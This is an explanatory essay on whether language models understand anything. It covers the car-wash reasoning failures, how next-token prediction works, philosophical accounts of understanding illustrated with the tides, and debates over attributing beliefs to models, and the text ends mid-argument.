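# Whether language models understand: what the claim means and how to describe the models without it

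## The dispute and the background it needs

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Most are then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Since OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, the success of language models has divided computer scientists, linguists and philosophers over whether such systems understand anything. An attribution of understanding is a claim that a system understands a particular thing, such as a sentence, a subject or a task. The dispute also matters in practice, because a doctor or judge who consults a model has to decide how far to trust its answer.

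Two people can read the same exchange and disagree about whether the model understood it. Early in 2026, a question circulated online in which a user wants their car washed, lives 50 metres from the car wash, and asks whether to walk or drive. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces replies from Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek, both of which recommended walking. Each reply gave three numbered reasons in fluent English, and one made an exception for people with limited mobility, but neither took into account that the car has to be at the car wash.

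One reader concludes that the models show no understanding here, because advice about short distances usually favours walking and the models reproduced that advice. Experiments in *The Model Says Walk* (2026) support this view. Six of the seven models tested leaned towards walking under all six phrasings of the question. The models' answers depended mostly on the stated distance. Hiding or contradicting it moved every model towards driving, while altering the stated goal had smaller effects in no consistent direction.

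Another reader, looking at what else such systems can do, concludes that the models have what they need to answer the car-wash question but fail to use it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, wrote that he had not necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question twenty times and got no correct answers. When Jo instructed the model to set out the situation and the task before recommending anything, 85% of the answers were correct. When Jo instead supplied facts about the car and where it was parked, only 30% were correct.

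In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when it received the instruction alone. When the same instruction was inside a long prompt like those companies use in their products, the rate fell to between 0 and 30%. Both readers can accept these results and find some support in them. They disagree about whether an ability that comes and goes like this should be called understanding.

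The car-wash failures are already dated. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the unevenness of Anthropic's newest model is no longer a matter of simple errors. Current models as a whole still make some simple errors. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed on every repeated try and every closely related variant. Most of the remaining errors, across all the models, concerned images.

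### How a language model works

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets these weights automatically. It starts with a network that performs poorly, measures its error on an example, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network processes these tokens and has no direct access to the letters. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use this to explain a well-known error, miscounting the letter r in "strawberry".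 They compare the error to a limit of perception, which is weak evidence about reasoning.

From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a well-trained model gives "be" a high probability. Training usually measures error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.9 for the right token gives an error of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce large errors. To write text, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the whole calculation on the longer sequence.

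This kind of prediction can be harder than it sounds. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The "language" has 17 symbols: fifteen tiles, the empty square and a full stop. Each "sentence" gives the starting board in 16 symbols, then lists in order the tiles that move to solve the puzzle. Once the board is given, predicting the next symbol means choosing the next move. Bhatia suggests that a model that did this reliably for any scrambled board would arguably have learned to solve the puzzle.

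The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and each of its layers revises these vectors based on the surrounding text. An operation called attention brings in this context. Keller and Eisenmann's example is "bat", whose vector may at first contain information about both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" appears earlier in the text, attention can remove the information about the animal. Every layer runs many such operations in parallel. They read from a shared internal state, the residual stream, and write their results back into it for later layers to use. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare this to a jury whose members change every morning, with only the pile of notes on the table carried over. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final state.

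A network at this stage continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of requests with good responses and then on human ratings of its own outputs, to make the responses people prefer more likely. Many recent models are also trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are ordinary tokens that the model takes back in as input, so it can do many rounds of calculation on a hard question instead of one.

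These facts rule out the argument that language models cannot reason because developers train them to predict tokens and predicting tokens is therefore all they do. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls this the redescription fallacy. The argument overlooks the later training and mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Rejecting the argument does not show that the models do reason or understand. Someone has to examine the finished model to find out.

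### What there is to understand

The question "Do language models understand?" is incomplete. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is what it might understand. People in this dispute often talk past one another because they don't specify T.

The car-wash replies show that a model can do well on one target of understanding and fail on another. Their grammar and idiom are evidence about whether a model understands a *language*. They also reflected the distance and the choice on offer, which is some evidence that the model understood the *sentence*, though one could fairly object that anyone who forgets the car has missed what the sentence asks. The replies failed at the *task*, which was to give useful advice to someone who wants a clean car. Another target is *why* a person should drive. With only the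 helpful instruction in its prompt, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned in all 100 trials that the car must be at the car wash. Understanding a whole *subject* requires much more than any of this. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case and needs to know whether it has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are connected.

A claim about understanding should also specify the system carefully. Chen and colleagues distinguish a general type of system, such as language models as a class; one particular trained model; that model with outside resources, such as a search engine or a person's step-by-step instructions; and the model and the person taken as a single unit. Jo's 85% figure is for a model with instructions from a person. The sentence "language models do not understand language" is about the entire class, so one model's bad answer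 in February 2026 is weak evidence for it, as one good proof is for the opposite claim.

### Three positions

Grzankowski and colleagues define inflationism as the view that at least some attributions of mentality to language models are accurate or appropriate. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend it for mental states in general, while remaining neutral on consciousness. Anders Søgaard defends it for the understanding of meaning. Grzankowski and colleagues favour a modest version, which permits talk of knowledge, belief and desire on undemanding readings of those words and urges more caution about conscious experience. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further than most. Nguyen (2026) reports in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that Hinton holds that today's models understand language and can have experiences in the way humans do.

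Deflationists deny that such terms apply and would replace them with statistical or mathematical descriptions. Queloz and Beckmann count Noam Chomsky, Gary Marcus, Luciano Floridi and Emily Bender among them; Bender also helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots". Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, makes a more limited denial. He says that current systems plan and reason poorly and do not understand the world, which leaves open the possibility that a later machine could. Bender and Alexander Koller argue that training on text alone supplies the form of language without its meaning, and on their view a better score on the same kind of test would not change this conclusion. Nguyen observes that the parties to such disputes often disagree less about the evidence than about which criteria are necessary.

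The third camp thinks the question doesn't matter as long as the outputs are good. Queloz and Beckmann call its members indifferentists, and cite Maya Krishnan as well as Nicholas Carlini and Tim Scarfe. They remark that people practise the position more often than they defend it in print. It has obvious appeal for anyone who uses a model as a tool and can check the result, but Queloz and Beckmann object that the doctor with the puzzling case cannot easily do so.

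Few people accept every mental term for language models or reject them all. Someone may accept that a model "knows" the capital of France but refuse to say that it "understands" grief.

### How the word entered the field

Computer scientists called the interpretation of text by machine "natural language understanding" long before chatbots were capable enough to prompt serious debate. The label implied little about whether the machines understood. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) recall in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that until recently AI researchers generally agreed that their systems did not understand data as humans do.

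The word "understanding" then entered the names of benchmarks, the standard tests the field uses to measure progress. The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), from 2018, and its successor SuperGLUE, from 2019, include tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and whether the answer to a question is yes or no. Keller and Eisenmann describe how BERT, an early relative of today's models, brought GLUE scores close to the maximum much sooner than expected. SuperGLUE was meant to be harder, but by 2022 Google's PaLM often matched or surpassed people on these tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still lists MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) under the heading "Understanding".

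If the tests' names were taken literally, machines understood language by about 2020, but few people said they did. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that the names presuppose that a high score requires humanlike understanding, which the tests ought to establish. On one test of reasoning about arguments, BERT came near human performance, but it did no better than guessing once researchers removed the clues provided by words such as "not".

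Mitchell and Krakauer's 2023 journal survey of the debate remains the usual starting point. It reduces the dispute to a few questions. Is it a category error to talk of understanding in these models, one that confuses links between tokens with links between tokens and experience? If not, are the models building something like human concepts, and do larger models build better ones? Or do they lack such concepts but still do everything that understanding does for people, through correlations on a vast scale? In that case, would it still make sense to call those correlations shortcuts? Mitchell and Krakauer judged that the tests of the time could not settle these questions, and suggested that the field might have produced a new, nonhuman mode of understanding. The models have changed more since then than Mitchell's diagnosis has. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About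 AI Intelligence?* reported her view that adequate methods for measuring machine cognition are still lacking.

In May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked language-processing researchers whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand natural language in a non-trivial sense (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. When the model also had access to images or other kinds of data, 67% agreed. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure how well a model understands.

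The 51% comes from the 327 respondents who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible, though Mitchell and Krakauer attribute it to all 480 people who completed the survey. Americans were overrepresented among the 327, and 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, so agreement in a more representative sample might well have been below half. The question was also about what is possible in principle, so the result is a poor guide to what anyone thought of GPT-3, let alone of the models of 2026, many of which take in images and sound. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked respondents to answer by whatever definition they thought the field should use. Many commented that they would have preferred a definition, though no more than 5% called any of the questions ill-posed.

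## What it is to understand something

Philosophers usually begin by separating understanding from knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports Duncan Pritchard's example of someone who learns from a reliable source that the Moon's gravity causes the tides. That person now knows why there are tides, but Pritchard expects them to keep asking questions until they see how the cause produces the effect. Most coasts have two high tides a day, but someone who knows only that the Moon pulls on the sea could reasonably expect one, when the coast faces the Moon.

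This person doesn't know that the Moon's pull weakens with distance. The Moon pulls the water on the near side of the Earth more strongly than it pulls the Earth's centre, and the water on the far side less strongly. Relative to the centre, the near water moves towards the Moon and the far water lags behind, which makes two bulges. The Earth turns underneath them, so a coast passes through both. High tides come about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart, rather than exactly 12 hours, because the Moon moves along its orbit in the meantime.

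Let M be the Moon's mass, d its distance from the Earth's centre, r the Earth's radius and G the gravitational constant. The pull on the near side exceeds the pull at the centre by

GM/(d − r)² − GM/d² ≈ 2GMr/d³

The pull at the centre exceeds the pull on the far side by almost the same amount, so the two bulges are about equal. This textbook explanation applies to an ocean of even depth with no land. Real coastlines change the pattern, and parts of the Gulf of Mexico have only one high tide a day.

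A language model can write all of this out, but textbooks and websites explain the tides so often that a good paragraph from a model is weak evidence of anything more than recall. The same would be true of a paragraph from a student who had memorised the page.

Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, expresses the difference between knowing why and understanding why in the notation of logic. A person knows why φ is the case if there is some explanation t that they know to explain φ:

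∃t K(t : φ)

To understand why φ is the case, they also need an explanation of why the first explanation works:

∃t₁∃t₂ K(t₂ : (t₁ : φ))

For the tides, t₁ is the Moon's gravity and t₂ is its uneven pull. Wei's logic also has levels of understanding, from minimal through everyday and scientific to an ideal limit. A child who mentions gravity may count as understanding an orbit by the standards of a classroom but not by those of a university seminar. In some disputes about language models, each side may be holding the model to a different level.

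Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge. On this view, people can be wrong about whether they understand something, and luck can prevent understanding just as it prevents knowledge when someone reaches a true belief by accident. Jonathan Kvanvig disagrees about luck. He imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every error in a bad history book into a truth, and thinks this reader could come to understand the history.

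The disagreement matters for language models because they learn from text that mixes sound and unsound explanations. On Kvanvig's view, a learner can understand something learned from an unreliable source, as long as the learner's grasp of it is accurate and fits their evidence. On Grimm's view, a model that answers correctly might still not understand, because of how it came by its answers.

### Causes, abilities and connections

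Many accounts of understanding use the words "grasp" or "see", which then need explaining. According to James Woodward, as Chen and colleagues describe his view, they amount to being able to answer the question "What if things had been different?" Someone who understands the tides can say what would happen if the Moon were twice as far away. Its effect on the tides would fall to an eighth, because the effect decreases with the cube of the distance. Without the Moon, the Sun would still raise two high tides a day, about twelve hours apart and less than half as strong. If the Earth took as long to turn once as the Moon takes to orbit it, the bulges would stay in place and the Moon would cause no daily rise and fall.

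These questions are about changes to the cause. A tide clock predicts high water, but moving its hands doesn't change the tide. A language model would have to distinguish changing a cause from changing something that only predicts the effect, and answer correctly about arrangements of planets and moons that its training text probably doesn't contain.

Michael Strevens holds that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. In his account, the explanation can be an argument whose steps mirror the causal process, as the steps from uneven pull to bulges to high tides do. A model can produce this argument, but it is an open question whether the model grasps it. Strevens has since explained grasping a property as, roughly, being able to recognise instances of it. For a model that receives only text, it is also unclear whether recognising a description of uneven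 pull is enough.

Alison Hills replaces the single act of grasping with a list. On her account, someone who understands why something is so has a correct belief about the reason and can, in the right sort of circumstances, do the following to some degree:

1. follow another person's explanation of it, such as a teacher's account of the two bulges;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. draw the conclusion from the reason, inferring two high tides from the uneven pull and the turning Earth;
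4. draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason, inferring that the Sun must raise two high tides as well;
5. supply the reason when given the fact;
6. supply a similar reason for a similar fact, such as why high tides are higher than usual at new and full Moon.

A student who had only memorised a page about the Moon would struggle with the fourth and sixth items. The test has to be harder for a language model, because textbooks also cover the Sun's tides and the phases of the Moon. A tester would need similar cases that nobody has written about, such as an invented planet with two moons.

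The phrase "in the right sort of circumstances" is also open to interpretation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the car-wash question, but usually got it right with Jo's instruction to set out the situation and the task first. One could treat that instruction as a suitable circumstance, like giving a student time to think, or as help that does part of the task for the model. Hills's requirement of belief is a separate obstacle. Chen and colleagues note that it is controversial whether current AI systems have beliefs, and they suggest that accounts of this sort could instead use other representations with similar content.

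People claim to understand whole subjects as well as single facts. Philosophers call understanding a subject objectual understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* quotes Kvanvig's examples of "the presidency, or the president, or politics". He requires a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual connections between the pieces of information that make up the subject. Someone who understands the tides in this sense connects the two daily tides with their shift of 50 minutes a day and with the monthly cycle of larger and smaller tides. A language model might state each of these facts correctly on separate occasions without connecting them. Contradictory answers would be one sign of this.

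Catherine Elgin also emphasises connections and what people can do with them, such as drawing new inferences and handling new cases. But Kvanvig holds that understanding requires accurate information, whereas Elgin allows it to contain useful falsehoods. The two smooth bulges are one such falsehood, since no real ocean has them. Philosophers who insist on truth reply that idealisations help only through the accurate information they carry. If a model explained the tides by two bulges without mentioning coastlines, Elgin could credit it with understanding more readily than Kvanvig could.

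Grimm's later work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, comes closest to Woodward's. On this view, people grasp how things depend on one another, and Grimm compares this grasp to a "mobile" map. Each point on the map stands for a quantity that can change, such as the Moon's distance or the length of the day. To take in the map properly, a mind has to anticipate how a change at one point will affect the others. To understand in this sense, a language model would need internal states that stand for such quantities and change together in the right way.

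### Few principles for many facts

Other philosophers tie understanding to economy. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher argued in 1981 that it does so instead by using the same few patterns of argument to derive descriptions of many phenomena. Newton's laws cover falling stones, the orbit of the Moon and the tides, so someone who understands the tides in this way needs no separate principle for them. To meet this standard, a language model would have to use a common procedure for all three, and its answers alone may not show whether it does.

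Daniel Wilkenfeld turned this idea into a condition on individual people in 2018. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, summarise it as follows: a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that they have a representation, and a process for using it, that yield useful information about the phenomenon from a shorter description. The standard way to measure this adds two lengths. If D is a body of data and M is a model of it, then M compresses D when

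L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D)

L(M) is the length of the model's description. L(D | M) is the length of what a person must still write down once they have the model, such as starting values and exceptions. L(D) is the length of the data on their own.

A harbour with two tides a day has about 705 high tides a year. The rule "12 hours and 25 minutes after the last one" shortens a list of their times to the first time and some small corrections, but it leaves out the Moon. Someone who has only this rule has some understanding of the tides by Wilkenfeld's condition, but hardly any by Woodward's, because they cannot say how the tides would change if the Moon were farther away.

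Training a language model to predict text also makes it better at compressing text. An ideal code uses −log₂ P bits for a token to which the model gave probability P, so the training error also measures L(D | M), the encoded length of the text given the model. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, concluded from this link that good enough prediction brings understanding with it. In his example, predicting the name of the culprit in a detective story takes some grasp of the clues.

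Queloz and Beckmann accept that compression and understanding are linked but deny that they are the same thing. A stenographer could shorten an astronomer's records by abbreviating the words, without learning anything about planets, whereas Kepler shortened the same kind of records by finding the shape of the orbits. Both compressions exploit some structure, so it is useful to ask which structure a language model has captured, for example that of the tides or only that of sentences about tides.

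### What a system has inside and what it can do

These accounts were all written with people in mind, and a person who can explain the tides well usually has the abilities and the connections too. A machine can have some of these without the others. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish model-based accounts, on which understanding consists in what the system has inside, such as representations or algorithms, from ability-based accounts, on which it consists in what the system can do. Friedman and Kitcher's concern with principles fits the model-based group more easily, and Woodward's questions and Hills's list fit the ability-based group.

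Their illustration uses two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured distances and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It ignores air resistance and gets 76%. Someone who equates understanding with the test score will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, but someone who considers how the programs work internally will prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time.

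A better test removes part of this disagreement. LOOK-UP fails for a time missing from its table, while EQUATION still gives a prediction. An ability-based account that gives weight to new cases can therefore favour EQUATION as well. Such an account must still specify how far the ability extends, because success in a vacuum does not show an understanding of falling objects in general. The opposite difficulty for model-based accounts is that a system might contain the right information and never use it, like a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it.

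Either type of account can have further requirements. One is etiological, meaning that the model or ability must have come from the thing understood, through the right chain of causes. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has talked at length with a patient called Alex. Another Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in the same state. Anyone who says that the system understands only the first Alex is relying on history, since nothing inside the system or in its behaviour separates the two. For the tides, the chain runs through the people who watched the sea and wrote about it. The dispute over learning from text alone is partly about whether that kind of chain is good enough.

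A phenomenological requirement is that a person must experience something to understand it. This is not very plausible for the tides, which nobody needs to feel to understand, but it is more plausible for grief or love.

### Real but fractured understanding

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) defines understanding in a way meant to cover both people and machines. A system S has "systematic understanding" of a property p of a target T to the extent that it meets four conditions. First, S contains a part, M, that works as an adequate model of some aspect of T. Second, M tracks p without memorising it. Third, stable "bridge principles" connect the terms of M with those of T. In a language model, these would include the rules that turn text into tokens and outputs back into text. Fourth, S can use M to derive p, at least approximately.

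To rule out memorisation, Freeborn proposes changing only features that are irrelevant to p:

p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω))

Here ω is a situation, π is a change that should not matter, and p̂ is the system's prediction. For example, renaming the harbour should not alter the predicted number of high tides. This is a necessary condition, and understanding increases with the range of such changes that leave the predictions the same. The last of the four conditions requires the system itself to use the information. Training a separate program to read information out of a network shows that the information is there, but that is not enough for the network to understand anything by means of it.

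In one of Freeborn's examples, whether the last condition is met depends on what counts as part of the system. A small network learned from 262,144 points in space, each labelled with a number that is zero on the surface of a ring. The training data did not state how many holes a ring has, but the surface defined by the network's outputs had exactly one. A separate program has to extract that surface and count its holes. The paper treats this program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. If it is only a tool, the network alone does not meet the last condition.

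Freeborn concludes that deep learning systems, meaning neural networks with many layers, often do have systematic understanding, but that it tends to fall short of the scientific ideal. That ideal is a small set of explicit principles, derived from something more basic, that covers many cases. The "fractured understanding hypothesis" lists five ways in which networks typically miss it:

- their internal variables do not match the natural variables of the subject;
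- they use a patchwork of local rules in place of a few general ones;
- a small, harmless change in the input can move them from one patch to another and change the answer;
- they rely on regularities that hold only in the training data;
- they mix up factors that would be more useful kept apart.

For example, a network that learned to predict a planet's position in the sky directly from the date picked up real cycles but no general model of orbits. It did better when it had to work with the few numbers that describe an ellipse, but that meant the designer had supplied the shape of the orbit. According to the paper, training finds patchworks easily, and once the error is low, the basic training goal does little to reward a tidier solution. Some networks do learn a single general procedure when the task has a simple rule and training also favours simplicity.

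For the tides, the hypothesis suggests that a model will be reliable about the Earth and the Moon but go wrong on a planet with two moons, though the same formula covers both. The hypothesis is hard to refute as it stands because it describes what networks "often" do, allows exceptions, and includes no measure of how fractured a system is. Its four worked examples are also small and well defined, and Freeborn leaves language models for later work. That work would need to investigate separately whether the models understand language and whether that gives them an understanding of the world. Fracture alone would not distinguish machines from people either. A physicist catching a ball does not solve Newton's equations, and Freeborn accepts that much human understanding is also a patchwork.

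### What the concept is for

Queloz and Beckmann propose that the concept of understanding developed as a proxy for robust competence, meaning competence that survives a change of circumstances. People could simply keep track of who succeeds, but success is slow to observe. A captain choosing a harbour pilot wants someone who will cope with unusual conditions, and a record of ordinary days is a poor guide to that. It is quicker to ask the pilot what the tide will do at full Moon after a week of strong wind. The concept therefore helps people decide whom to trust and whom to learn from. Queloz and Beckmann base their proposal on social needs and have no historical evidence that the concept arose this way, but it explains why people treat erratic failure as a sign that understanding is missing.

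Their definition follows from this purpose. A system understands a domain if and only if it has a "structure-sensitive mental model" that helps it to predict and compress data from that domain. Competence alone is insufficient, since it can have other sources, such as strength or reflexes. The best model minimises

L(D_future | M) + λL(M)

The first term is small when the model predicts new data well, and the second is small when the model is simple. The number λ sets how much simplicity counts. It counts a lot for people, because they have to remember what they understand, demonstrate it in conversation and teach it to others. Developers of language models mostly reward prediction. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this results in "opaque" understanding, which predicts well through a model too complex to state or pass on. Their example of "elegant" understanding, which combines strong prediction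 with simplicity, is Newton's physics.

This account treats ability as evidence of understanding and names five signs: concise explanation from principles, accurate prediction, success on hard cases, correct answers to what-if questions, and errors that follow a pattern. These signs work for people because people find it hard to produce them all without a suitable mental model. Concise explanation is probably the least reliable sign for a language model, which was trained on a vast number of such explanations. Patterned errors also need careful interpretation, because the pattern may come from a model of something else. Someone who relies on the two bulges will be wrong about the Gulf of Mexico, and the bulges explain the mistake. The car-wash errors also followed a pattern, since the answers depended mostly on the distance, but that pattern suggests a model of advice about short trips rather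 than of washing a car.

### Opposite verdicts on one model

Chen and colleagues describe a real system on which the accounts disagree. It was trained on records of taxi journeys and predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. It understood the city if understanding means predicting routes well, but not if understanding requires an accurate internal map. A test with closed roads and detours might reduce the disagreement, if the false streets led to bad routes.

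More testing would not settle every case. Suppose a language model answers all questions about tides correctly, including ones about missing moons and invented planets, and researchers trace the answers to dozens of separate mechanisms, each reliable for its own kind of question. The model meets Woodward's condition and has the abilities on Hills's list. By Kitcher's standard it understands little, because no common pattern connects its answers. Under Freeborn's conditions it can have a real but fractured understanding, as long as the mechanisms do more than store answers. Queloz and Beckmann could call its understanding opaque.

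The verdicts change if a language model contains a single compact representation of the Moon's uneven pull but uses it only when prompted to reason from causes. A model-based account can credit the language model with understanding because it contains this representation. With ordinary prompts, the language model fails Woodward's condition, and it meets Freeborn's last condition only if the instruction to reason from causes counts as part of the system.

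The requirements of history and experience matter more for other subjects. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has found internal states that correspond to the main features of anxiety, another has excellent test results, a third points to the system's training and its interactions with the world, and the fourth asks whether it experiences anxiety at all. They could agree on every fact about the system and still reach different conclusions. The same disagreement could affect whether people let such a system treat patients or prescribe medication.

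## Whether the right behaviour is enough

In 1950 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, proposed testing machines by conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. According to *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing thought that people should count a machine as intelligent if it could pass for human in this test.

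The test doesn't cover any particular subject, so it is a poor way to find out whether a system understands a given thing. A machine could pass while knowing as little about the tides as most people do, and one that answered every question about them perfectly might be recognised as a machine for that reason. The principle behind the test has held up better. Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate it with a remark by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad that someone who had written to a pen-pal for a lifetime could infer that the pen-pal had a mind without seeing them. It would therefore be arbitrary to deny a mind to a machine that wrote equally good letters, merely because it was a machine.

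In Harnad's example, behaviour is evidence of a mind. Some philosophers go further and hold that having a mind consists in behaving in the right way.

### Minds as patterns in behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that a system has a mental state if attributing that state is the best way to interpret or predict what the system does. Donald Davidson and David Lewis imagined an interpreter who meets a stranger and has to work out from scratch what the stranger thinks. The interpreter looks for a set of beliefs and desires that would make the stranger's words and actions mostly reasonable, and in which the beliefs are mostly true. On this view, if a set fits well, the stranger has those beliefs and desires.

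Daniel Dennett put more weight on prediction. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) explains his criterion with the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off depending on their neighbours' states. A "glider" is a group of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Working out cell by cell where a glider will be after 200 steps on a 100-by-100 grid takes two million calculations, because each of the 10,000 cells has to be updated 200 times. Someone who recognises the glider can divide 200 by four and move it 50 squares. Dennett counts the glider as a "real pattern" because describing it is more efficient than listing every cell, and he counts beliefs and desires as real for the same reason.

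Language models are good candidates for this treatment. Anyone who attributes to a model the belief that most coasts have two high tides a day can predict its answers to hundreds of differently worded questions. The model's weights also determine those answers, but nobody could work the answers out from the weights by hand. On the car-wash question, however, an interpreter who assumed that the models wanted to help and knew that the car had to be at the car wash would have expected them to say "drive". Assuming only that their answers depended mostly on the distance gave better predictions. Interpretationism can therefore support one attribution to a model and reject another.

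A common complaint is that this view attributes minds to too many things. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, answered that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. Dennett's criterion allows a partial defence. "It switches the heating on below 20 degrees" is as short as any statement about what a thermostat believes, so talking about its beliefs adds nothing. A chess computer is harder to exclude, since people do predict its moves by asking what would help it to win.

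Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the complaint by referring to "quasi-beliefs" instead of beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if people can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Chalmers leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief, and accepts that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has some quasi-beliefs. One could define quasi-understanding the same way. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the definition also covers ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that followed simple rules. One could say that ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about the person typing, yet to Congdon the difference between ELIZA and a current model feels like more than a matter of degree.

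### Behaviour as evidence

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a modest inflationism without committing themselves to interpretationism. They treat people's readiness to ascribe knowledge and beliefs to language models as evidence that the models have them, though other facts can defeat that evidence. They draw an analogy with the word "plant". Botanists corrected everyday usage by excluding kelp, but that usage also helped to fix which group of organisms the word was about. In the same way, anyone whose theory of belief excludes language models has to justify departing from how people talk.

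One argument against attributing mental states to a model is that its performance is unstable, which a later section examines. Another is that developers trained it to predict text, so its output needs no mental explanation. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that explanations based on training often do not compete with mental ones, since learning to predict text may include learning to reason, just as predicting the next symbol in the 15 puzzle means choosing a move. But the training text contains so many reports of pain and joy that it plausibly explains a model's own reports completely, whether or not the model feels anything. This is a good reason to be more cautious about attributing experience than belief.

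Grzankowski and colleagues use an undemanding definition of "belief" from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, on which a belief is an internal state that has a content, such as that there are two high tides a day, and has the effects beliefs normally have. This definition may leave out much of what belief involves in people, but they argue that it still identifies a real kind of mental state, which they call F-belief. Conversation alone cannot establish that a model has F-beliefs, because the definition concerns internal states. But Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for finding beliefs in a model's internals are too fragile unless they are grounded in behaviour.

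Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that rational deliberation, imaginative creativity and moral agency, like consciousness, may require much more than belief does. They do not say whether understanding does too, and the answer probably depends on what is being understood. On Hills's account, understanding why something is so requires a belief and a set of abilities. A modest inflationist could accept that a model has both in the case of the tides, but understanding grief may require more.

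Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a much stronger conclusion, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans. They start from an observation: when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They reach the rest through links that people rely on when they deal with one another:

- whatever understands questions in English knows what the words mean;
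- whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and therefore has beliefs;
- answering is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals;
- whatever can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to fit the questions, can reason.

The argument assumes that models understand questions, so it doesn't help someone who doubts that they do. Cappelen and Dever defend the assumption by arguing that people are excellent at detecting minds. Hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker, and ELIZA fooled people only briefly, if at all. If pressed, they would put people's reliability well above 99%.

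People earned that record in a world where nearly everything that talked fluently was a person. How much their judgment counts in the case of language models depends on how often a system without a mind would make the same impression:

odds of a mind afterwards = odds before × P(seems minded | has a mind) / P(seems minded | has no mind)

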